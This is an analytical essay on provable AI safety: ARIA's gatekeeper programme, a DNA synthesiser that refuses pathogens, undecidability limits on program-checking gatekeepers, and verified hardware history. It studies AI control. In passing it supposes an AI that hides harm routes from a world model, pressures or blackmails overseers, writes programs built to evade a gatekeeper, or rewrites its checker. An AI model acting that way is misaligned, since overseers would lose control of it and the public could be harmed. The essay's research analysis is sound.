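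Ammann's plan of May 2026 moved the £18 million to the tools for modelling and proof, and gave as a reason that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. That weaker prospect of agreement damages the original strategy more than the cancellation did, because Dalrymple's 5% threshold made sense only for parties who had agreed to hold back. Without an agreement, a safeguarded system has to win customers on its merits against competitors that need no proofs. The mathematics is unaffected, and a gatekeeper could still be the safest way to run a power grid even if governments don't require one.

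Ammann is more cautious than Tegmark and Omohundro about relying on untrusted AI. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the trusted base becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. A misaligned AI assistant that helped to write a world model might leave out a route to harm, and the proof checker could not detect the omission. She lists as an open question how far the approach depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable. To the extent that it does, proof does not replace alignment training and may need it.

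### Cybersecurity first

The revised programme begins with cybersecurity, where several of the hardest problems are easier. Tegmark and Omohundro had already said it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Much of the relevant environment is also software, which engineers can describe more exactly than a city or a human body. Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicate over the internet.

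The original gatekeeper would have limited what a particular AI system could do, whereas a firewall of this kind protects one target from any attacker, human or AI. The firewall could reduce the harm from AI systems whose developers never agreed to any limits, but it gives no grounds for trusting those systems. Ammann defers the combination of main controller, monitor and backup to later work on energy, transport and medical devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which leaves little time for that work.

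According to its public page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now inviting teams to build security software for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. Applicants must state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they have considered. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system, which is a sensible way to look for false assumptions. ARIA has not yet named the teams it chose in an earlier round.

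Work elsewhere gives some support to Dalrymple's forecast about AI and proof. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped to prove security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol. The researchers found no new weaknesses. When they ran the same system on older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and could not complete the proof. The project did not cover the whole Signal app, it built on earlier verification by the Signal Foundation, and people guided and reviewed the work at the main stages.

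## The DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make a pathogen

A DNA synthesiser is a machine that builds strands of DNA from a sequence the customer supplies, written in four letters that stand for DNA's four chemical units. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), synthesis is a natural place for a safeguard because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule.

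Supporters of provable safety have used the machine as an example since 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro borrowed a scenario from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic AI risks, in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. They wanted proofs to block the plan at every stage, including a condition that DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Nobody has built such a machine. The example is still a good test of the sufficiency claim, because engineers can describe the computer inside a synthesiser exactly, but the harm happens in living bodies.

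### Four possible guarantees

"A proof of safety" could refer to at least four properties, listed here from the least to the most ambitious.

| Property | What the model must describe | Does such a model exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs only signed software | The processor, the signature scheme and the attacker's powers | Yes for the digital parts, only partly for physical tampering |
| It refuses every sequence that matches a fixed list | Strings of letters and a rule for matching them | Yes |
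| It refuses every sequence that would yield a dangerous organism | What any piece of DNA can do in a living thing | No |
| Its use never harms anyone | All of the above, plus the people who handle its products | No |

**Signed software.** A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A proof would show that the machine checks the signature of every program before running it. It would assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key, and that the chip behaves as its designers described it. The second assumption can fail, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that detect tampering and erase the keys, but they list a formal model of tamper detection among the unsolved problems. The proof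 would also not show what the signed software does with an order for dangerous DNA.

If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden DNA sequences, it concerns only letters, and the machine must refuse any order that matches an entry under a stated matching rule. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters, so nobody could test the machine on all of them, but a proof about the matching program would cover every one without any biology. Dalrymple and colleagues count "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early tasks for their approach. A proof about refusals is not quite enough, though, because the machine's chemistry must also produce the molecule that the letters describe.

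The screening service SecureDNA already compares orders with a curated database of hazards, while keeping both the orders and the database secret. According to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), it lets honest laboratories check what customers ask for, and a separate procedure lets qualified customers order certain dangerous sequences. Security researchers have built formal models of these procedures and stated their security goals precisely. A synthesiser that ran only signed software would rely less on the laboratory's honesty, because the owner could not simply remove the screening program.

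The list itself is the weak point. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that work published in 2025 found gaps in list-based screening, and that AI-assisted design strains it further. The proof can be flawless despite these gaps, because the specification refers to the list, not to whether a sequence is dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious synthesiser. Its specification requires it to reject any sequence that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences that could benefit human health. These requirements conflict for sequences with both kinds of use, so someone would have to add a rule for those. An AI "bioengineering agent" would verify that the risk of harmful uses of each sequence stays below a conservative limit. The world model is harder to supply, because it has to capture "the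 relationship between molecular structures and pathology" and no such model exists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models soundly derived from physical law as a research goal and describes them as still "challenging to construct".

Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". For a synthesiser, that would require a definition of harm and a model of everyone who might handle its products, including careless technicians and criminals. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed. A list of known hazards is a measurable substitute for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say such substitutes may track harm well in normal conditions but can stop doing so once a capable system starts optimising for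 them.

The big jump in difficulty is from proving that the synthesiser will never make anything on a fixed list to proving that it will never make a dangerous organism. A programmer who joined the debate compared this to software. Proving that a program withstands attack requires understanding that program, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database requires understanding every database it might contact. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless is like the second case, because it requires understanding the human body.

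### Dickson's three objections

Andrew Dickson has written one of the most detailed critiques of the synthesiser example. He starts from a general scepticism about such proofs. Proving that a drone could not crash, or that a synthesiser could not make anything dangerous, would be worth a lot of money, so he would expect several such proofs to exist already if they were remotely practical.

Dickson's first specific objection is that a formal proof derives its conclusions from a complete set of written rules, and neither biology nor chemistry has anything like that. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion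 cells, so simulating one body for one year would be almost 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

Dickson also points out that even perfect rules are no use for prediction without data about the starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They suggest inferring those facts from observations and allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model, and deserves more than a footnote.

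Finally, a proof is about symbols, and someone still has to check that the symbols match the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check that bugs would not crash the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%. Similarly, a real synthesiser may differ from the one in the proof because of a manufacturing defect or a back door. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular device, but she agrees that this works only if the hardware is trustworthy too.

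One defender of the framework complained that Dickson had attacked a proposal nobody made, since Dalrymple and colleagues asked only for a machine that cannot make *certain* pathogens. The complaint is fair about the fixed list, which needs no simulated bodies, but not about the bioengineering agent, which is supposed to bound the risk of any sequence it receives. The gap between symbols and the world affects all four guarantees to different degrees. Engineers can measure how closely a chip follows its circuit diagram far better than anyone can measure how closely a model of disease matches real disease.

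### The biology a proof would need

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, and he describes himself as a supporter of formal verification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He argued that scientists do not know what all human DNA is for, and that about 40% of human RNA (the working copies that cells make of DNA) is unknown. Researchers recently discovered RNA in the human gut that folds into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does. A proof would also need quantum chemistry to work out how molecules interact.

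The thousand years is a figure of speech, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A biologist can show that a sequence is dangerous by finding one way it causes harm, but showing that it is safe means ruling out every way, including those that depend on parts of the body nobody yet understands.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a world model only moves the problem, from showing directly that the system is safe to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing particular dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't arise. But a list of threats also rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit.

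### Ammann's reply: a model need not be exact

Ammann thinks people who raise the objections about rules and data are asking for the wrong kind of model. A model can support a valid proof without being exact, as long as it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, and possibly much that cannot. Nobody has to measure the starting state precisely either, because the proof can cover every starting state within a range.

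Omohundro offers a mathematical example in which a limit holds for ever and nobody has to simulate anything. A weight of mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, the law of motion is m × (acceleration) = −kx. Define the energy as

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Its rate of change is v × (m × acceleration + kx), which the law of motion makes zero, so E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, and therefore

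|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

at all times. Someone who knows only an upper limit on E still gets a limit on how far the weight can move, whatever its exact starting position and speed.

Ammann applies the same thinking to viruses. Predicting how many times a particular patient will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. She argues that we could guarantee a virus cannot infect people by checking each protein it can make against each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pairing could let the virus in. She accepts that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. To permit some of these, she suggests allowing sequences for which scientists already have an antibody that neutralises the threat, and refusing those for which no antibody can work. She describes the scheme as too hard for current technology but within reach if AI speeds up science enough.

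This is a good answer to the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough, because it replaces an impossible prediction with the narrower question of whether a virus can enter a cell. But that question leaves out some harms in the original specification, such as toxic chemicals, which can hurt people without infecting them. Someone must also show that the model is sound, meaning that it never omits a real route into the cell. For the spring, the limit follows from a single equation that physicists have tested for centuries. Nobody has a comparable equation for a human cell, so the evidence for soundness would have to come from the same incomplete biology that Hatfield-Dodds described.

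### What a wider model costs

When biologists are unsure, they can keep the model sound by allowing for more possibilities, but the machine then refuses more orders, as an invented example shows.

Suppose every sequence has a true danger score between 0 and 100, and a score of 60 or more means a dangerous organism. Nobody can observe the true score, but a computer model predicts it with an error of at most e points. The machine fills an order only if the predicted score plus e is below 60. The true score is at most the prediction plus e, which proves that the machine never fills an order whose true score is 60 or more.

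Now suppose that the machine receives 1,000 legitimate orders, with predicted scores spread evenly from 0 to 50.

| Allowance for error, e | Machine fills orders with predictions below | Legitimate orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | None |
| 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 35 | 25 | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 800 |
| 60 | 0 | All 1,000 |

The same proof works in every row, but with an allowance of 50 points the machine turns away four out of five legitimate customers, and with 60 it fills no orders. A machine that never fills an order satisfies any specification that only requires refusals, just as the thermostat that never turned on its heater satisfied a maximum temperature limit. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this by also requiring the machine to accept beneficial sequences, but with a wide allowance no machine could meet both requirements.

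A manufacturer might be tempted to choose a small allowance to keep its customers. If the model's worst error is 45 points and the manufacturer assumes 10, the proof is still valid but its assumption is false, and the risk reappears as P(A fails). The allowance can safely shrink only when biologists learn enough to make better predictions, and better proof tools would not change that. Until then, laboratories facing an 80% refusal rate would probably look for a synthesiser without the check.

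Whether over-approximation is practical therefore depends on the subject. A power grid has few uncertain quantities and meters track them constantly, so the allowance can be small. Braking a car also involves few quantities, although road conditions make some of them hard to determine. With DNA, the uncertainty covers much of human biology. The usual remedies for a wrong model are also weaker for DNA. A grid operator who sees an unexpected reading can disconnect the cars within minutes, but the first sign of a wrong disease model might be a sick person. Approving the synthesiser for only an hour at a time doesn't help much either, because an organism made in that hour can keep causing harm long afterwards.

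### Omohundro's reply: design for proof

Omohundro agrees with many of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He answers the common objection that no method can check every possible program by arguing that nobody needs one, because engineers can design systems from the start to be provably safe. He says the same about physical machines. He acknowledges the lack of existing examples, but expects proofs to become much easier to produce as AI improves, and more necessary as attackers get better tools.

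He also argues that science has more formal rules than Dickson allows. Physicists have a complete theory of the basic forces in everyday conditions, and engineers have precise rules for building things such as bridges. A computer could check a proof that a bridge design follows all those rules. One critic replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. A proof that a DNA order contains nothing on a list of known hazards has the same weakness, because customers may be looking for hazards the list leaves out.

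Omohundro's proposal for the synthesiser is much simpler than Dickson supposed. He accepts that AI cannot yet tell whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful, and thinks machines should refuse unfamiliar sequences until someone has shown them to be safe. A machine would make a sequence only if the sequence carried a digital signature from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research. A secure chip would check the signature and erase its keys if anyone tampered with the chip. The guarantee resembles the one about signed software, except that signatures now cover the requested sequence as well as the program.

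This design avoids most of Dickson's objections because the proof needs no model of the human body. It also deals with the gaps in a list of hazards, since the machine refuses any sequence that nobody has approved. The drawback is that researchers, who often need new sequences, would have to wait for a signature each time. If the hardware works as intended, users would have good reason to trust that the machine makes only what the committee has signed. The committee would still have to judge which sequences are safe, using current biology. Its members could also become targets. Tegmark and Omohundro, discussing nuclear weapons and other high-risk facilities, warn that an advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge.

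## The gatekeeper that must judge every program

A DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences never has to judge an unfamiliar one. A gatekeeper for software would be far more useful if it could judge any program it received. Some critics of provable safety argue that such a gatekeeper is impossible, citing mathematics from the 1930s.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Perez-Acle, preprint, November 2026) applies that mathematics to AI agents that write short programs. Before each program runs, a gatekeeper must examine its code and approve or reject it. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden, and it must back every verdict with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Perez-Acle proved that, for three ordinary rules, the two rulebooks cannot both be complete.

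### Programs that never stop

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The *halting problem* is to find one method that determines, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day.

Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The program would loop forever if the method predicted that it would stop, and stop if the method predicted that it would loop, so the method would be wrong about this program either way.

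Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Printing the number 7 is one such property. A programmer can take any program M and write a new one that silently runs M to the end and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if M stops, so a method for identifying programs that print 7 would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page.

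*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) applies the same construction to harm. A program written to run M and then do something harmful is safe only if M never stops, so deciding whether the program is safe means deciding whether M ever stops.

### A program whose safety is an open problem

Perez-Acle's best example uses Goldbach's conjecture instead of an unknown program M. The conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3 and 8 is 3 + 5. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. The program in the example goes through these even numbers in order, looking for two primes that add up to each. If it finds a number with no such pair, it opens a safe, which is the one thing it must never do.

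If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the program eventually reaches the first exception and opens the safe. Otherwise it searches for ever and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. A safety certificate from a gatekeeper that never certifies anything falsely would therefore amount to a proof of the conjecture.

Testing doesn't help, because mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and the program therefore passes every feasible test. Perez-Acle ran it up to 2,000,004 and the safe stayed shut. He also ran a similar program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, and it failed the test at step 1,001.

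Someone may yet prove Goldbach's conjecture, so the Goldbach program doesn't show that the gatekeeper's job is impossible. The proof of impossibility replaces the program's search with an arbitrary program M. Suppose a rulebook could certify every safe program. For any M, we could write a new program that runs M and then opens the safe. We could run the new program while searching for a certificate that it is safe. If M stops, the safe opens. If M never stops, the new program is safe, so the search finds a certificate. Either way, we would learn whether M stops, which is impossible in general because it would solve the halting problem.

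### What a finite record can settle

A violation of "never open the safe" is easy to confirm, because anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it. Violations of Perez-Acle's other two rules are harder to confirm. *Confidentiality* requires a program's public output to be the same whatever the value of a secret bit. *Response* requires the program to answer every input eventually.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
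|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Never let output depend on the secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

"No" in the table means that no method works for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to confirm, such as one that contains no instruction for opening the safe.

If a program simply publishes its secret bit, two short runs, one for each value of the bit, expose the leak. But suppose one run has published 0 and the other has so far published nothing. If the second run publishes 0 an hour later and both then stop, the program complies. If the second run stays silent for ever, the program leaks, but an observer may never be able to be sure of this. Response is similarly hard to check, because a program fails only if it never answers. Also, no finite set of runs can show that a program answers every one of infinitely many inputs.

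These are cases of a general result, which Perez-Acle explains with a logbook. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category only if some finite part of its log settles the matter, whatever the program does later. A log can confirm that a program has opened a safe, but not that it never will, because the next step might open it. He therefore advises people who write rules to ask for something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. That makes compliance checkable, but it also changes the rule, because a program can sign its statement and then open the safe.

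He also shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never issue that certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. So the search never ends, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program. Perez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple certifiers, and none of them certified the program written against it.

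In this example, the worst outcome with a sound gatekeeper is that it refuses a program that does nothing. An attacker who writes such programs can make the gatekeeper refuse harmless code, but cannot make it admit harmful code.

### What a time limit buys

Real gatekeepers can usually stop a program that runs too long. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs its users' programs, limits the computation each transaction may use. If a program gets at most an hour, a gatekeeper can first run it for an hour in a sandbox, where its actions have no effect, to see whether it opens the safe.

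Perez-Acle showed that a gatekeeper that is always right cannot do much better than this on every program. His proof uses another contrary program, which runs the gatekeeper's code on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "permitted" it opens the safe, and if the verdict is "forbidden" it does nothing. A gatekeeper that finished in ten minutes would leave the program 50 minutes in which to prove it wrong. To be right, the gatekeeper has to take so long that the hour runs out before the program can act. (The exact bound allows for the overhead of running one program inside another.)

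He tried this on eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the whole limit was right every time. Each of the other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that tossed a coin, was wrong about its own contrary program at every limit.

Real computers have finite memory, so an always-correct checker is possible in principle, as the argument from listing every state suggested. But contrary programs that use m bits of memory can force the checker to take on the order of 2ᵐ steps, and it needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks.

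### How often do ordinary programs cause trouble?

Perez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each for a fixed number of steps and passed those that had not performed the forbidden act by then. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A test of 8 steps caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. That share fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. With 64 steps, the test missed only two unsafe programs of any length, and with 128 or more it missed none.

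Longer runs did not eliminate the errors in the confidentiality test. At every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. All 5,434 programs it wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret is, but at a speed that depends on the secret, so the outputs for two different secrets never match when the test stops.

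These rates describe randomly chosen instructions, which have little in common with what an AI agent writes, and Perez-Acle says they do not estimate how deployed agents behave. They also offer no assurance against someone trying to beat the test. By his formula for a simple delay loop, a program that counts down from 2,047 before opening the safe acts at step 4,097, one step after his longest test ends. He concludes that the obstacle is rare among ordinary programs but certain among programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. An AI system looking for a way around its limits would write programs to defeat it.

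### Sound, complete and fast

Three other papers from 2026 use different arguments to reach similar-sounding conclusions. Like Perez-Acle's, each has a single author, and none names a journal or conference that has reviewed it, so their arguments need more careful checking than usual.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A complete verifier certifies every system that deserves it, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. The argument has two halves, each with its own assumption.

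The first half assumes that the systems include ordinary large neural networks, or AI models that can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem applies to the second kind. Checking even simple properties of ordinary networks is an NP-complete problem. Nobody has a fast general method for solving such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Agarwal accepts that today's language models, with their fixed context windows and finite precision, belong with the ordinary networks.

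The second half assumes that alignment depends on behaviour beyond any finite set of inputs. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same answers on all of them. Agarwal's example is a family of classifiers that each output 1 when the input exceeds a threshold θ. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

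But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. Such a verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05 without trying any inputs. The second half therefore limits only what testing can show, not what can be proved. The three-way impossibility still holds because the first half alone establishes it, though for ordinary networks this relies on the unproved assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast method.

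Giving up any one property makes the other two attainable. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time, while a verifier that covers only part of the input range can be sound and fast. Agarwal trained a small network to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. A fast, sound method certified a region covering 49% of the square but could not certify one covering 64%. The network was only 95% accurate, so the method may have failed partly because of real errors in the network, and not because it was too conservative.

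### The argument from complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) starts its argument from the amount of information in a single case. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

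Hasan treats an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one long string x. The proof system must be sound, and a program must be able to list its proofs. Hasan also assumes that, at infinitely many lengths, a fixed share of strings comply with the policy, which ensures that some compliant strings are very complex. The theorem is that, above some threshold n, the proof system can never prove "x complies, and its complexity is greater than n".

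Suppose it could. A short program could then go through the proofs in order until it found one for a statement of this kind, and print the x that the statement names. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n this is far fewer than n bits, so the program is a short description of x, and the proved statement is false.

This derivation is sound, but the statement joins two claims, and only the one about complexity causes the difficulty. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that no such system can prove that a string's complexity exceeds a large enough threshold, whether or not the string complies with a policy. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, but that doesn't follow. If the policy is that a car's chosen speed must not exceed 30 miles an hour, a checker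 can confirm compliance by reading one number, however random the accompanying camera image is.

Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to every output, but the theorem doesn't support this recommendation. If complex cases really had no proofs of compliance, there would be no proof to attach in those cases.

### When the system changes

A certificate describes one version of a system. In the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether anyone can tell in advance that the system will still be safe after it next changes itself.

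Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. The rule may depend only on what the program does, not on its code, and it must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never produces output must count as unsafe, and so must its successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property of keeping the same status.

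From this, Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. The paper's own example contradicts this. There, a program is safe if it answers every input, and each change leaves it answering at most one. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of these successors. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe.

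We can still make the weaker claim that, for some kinds of change, no general method can predict whether a safe program will stay safe. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and each change makes the new version treat input 0 as the old one treated input 1. The new version is then safe only if the old one returns 0 on input 1. Deciding this for every safe program would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

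Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The thermostat is a counterexample. Its proof allowed 1 °C for sensor error and 0.5 °C for a minute of heating, so any switching point up to 23.5 °C keeps the room at or below 25 °C. If the thermostat can adjust its switching point only within that range, one proof covers every future version, even though its behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but the sacrifice may be small if the useful changes fit within the range.

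When changes are harder to foresee, a gate can require a proof for each new version and keep the old version running until the proof passes. Each proof covers code that has already been written, so the gate doesn't depend on predictions about arbitrary changes. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and would need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because it audits only the proofs it receives, which a small, fixed program can do. The arrangement fails if the AI can rewrite the checker, and it rejects every improvement that nobody can prove safe.

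### Admitting only what can be checked

The usual reply to these theorems, from Omohundro, is that engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this reply for AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They start with a finite set of operations proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, which produces an infinite family of programs that are all safe by construction. A journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

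Melo and colleagues also want every model to stop after a limited number of steps. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops, but an agent that calls it in a loop may run forever, so they add a counter that forces the loop to end. A separate program can then check each output and replace a bad one with a harmless default. This filter needs no proof about the network, as long as the network always finishes. The filter does need a correct definition of a bad output, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty.

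They are less convincing on computing time. They suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a manageable limit for checking a system exhaustively, but at a billion steps a second that would take about 38 million years. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine doesn't extend to all possible finite machines, for which no general method exists. That matters little to someone who has to certify one particular machine, but they would still face the long computing time.

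Perez-Acle's own paper contains the most precise version of the reply. Let P be the set of programs that comply with the rule, and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A that a machine can check, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. It may leave out any number of compliant programs that the gatekeeper isn't obliged to admit. If the obligation covers only two-line programs that load a number and return it, A can consist of exactly those programs, and checking whether a program is in A is trivial. If the obligation covers every safe program, O equals P, and no such A exists.

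Linux already has such a gatekeeper, the eBPF verifier. It allows small extension programs into the core of the operating system only when it can prove them safe, and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Proof-carrying code works the same way.

How many safe programs a gatekeeper rejects depends on how crude its check is. Perez-Acle determined exactly which machines in a large set of very small ones were safe, then tried the simplest possible rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For a comparable confidentiality rule, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful methods did much better on another collection, certifying 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs as safe without error. None of these figures measures how a gatekeeper would perform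 on the long programs that AI agents write.

### Which claims survive?

The theorems show that no gatekeeper can judge every program correctly, and that no pre-check can be always right and always quick. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that a safety property without a proof must have a violation can hold only for computers with finite memory, because when programs have no memory limit, every sound set of proof rules leaves some safe programs unproved.

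The claim that proof gives more assurance than testing still stands, and Perez-Acle's results give it some support, because no fixed length of test catches every unsafe program, while a valid proof covers any length of run. The British programme's gatekeeper refuses whatever its verifier cannot approve in time, so it does not have to judge every program and these theorems do not apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that verifiably safe general AI is impossible is therefore too strong. It holds for a verifier that must judge the AI's whole behaviour, but not for a fixed filter on the AI's actions, because such a filter can be verified without assuming anything about the AI.

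The theorems do not settle the sufficiency claim, because they assume that the specification is correct. Perez-Acle's forbidden act is an event that someone has already marked in the code, and he notes that it is not a model of harm. A gatekeeper with a perfect checkable set could still admit a program that hurts people in a way nobody marked. It is also unknown whether such a set would include enough useful programs. To find out, he proposes taking one application, stating what its gatekeeper must admit, and looking for a checkable set that fits.

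## The VIPER chip and the seL4 helicopter

No theorem about programs in general prevents engineers from verifying a particular computer, because they can choose a design simple enough to prove things about. Companies and governments have offered systems as verified since the 1980s, so we can compare what the proofs covered with what happened to the products. The British Ministry of Defence and its partners promoted the VIPER microprocessor as mathematically proved when much of the proof did not exist. The seL4 operating-system kernel came with a proof that covered its actual code, and it later withstood professional attackers who tried to reach the controls of an uncrewed helicopter.

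### What Cambridge proved about VIPER

Scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER for systems that people's lives depend on. One of them, Kershaw, argued in *The VIPER Microprocessor* (1987) that human error causes most accidents and that computers could in principle prevent many of them, but were not yet reliable enough. The designers kept the chip simple so that people could reason about it. It has few instructions, does not allow ordinary interrupts (signals that make a processor switch tasks), and stops if it detects an internal error.

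The designers described VIPER at several levels of detail, so that someone could prove each level correctly implements the one above. From early 1986 to late 1987, RSRE paid the University of Cambridge to do part of this work. Avra Cohn built the proofs there with HOL, the forerunner of the HOL Light prover. Her paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains how far she got.

| Level | What it describes | State of the proof |
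|---|---|---|
| Top level | What each instruction does to the memory and the visible registers | This is the specification |
| Major state level | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Cohn proved that it matches the top level |
| Block model | Units such as the memory and the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them | Cohn derived its behaviour but did not finish comparing it with the top level |
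| Gate level | The logic circuit | RSRE checked it by simulation, without a formal proof |
| Chip | A piece of silicon | Nobody can prove anything about it directly |

The finished proof did not show that VIPER does arithmetic correctly. The top two descriptions use the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so Cohn could prove that they match without working out what the unit does. She concluded that nobody could usefully call the chip verified on the basis of this proof.

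The block model does include arithmetic, and the proofs about it took several million inference steps. Cohn had to assume that nobody reset the machine mid-instruction and that it never timed out because of a memory failure. The top-level specification leaves out both events, so even a complete proof could have missed an error in how the chip resets.

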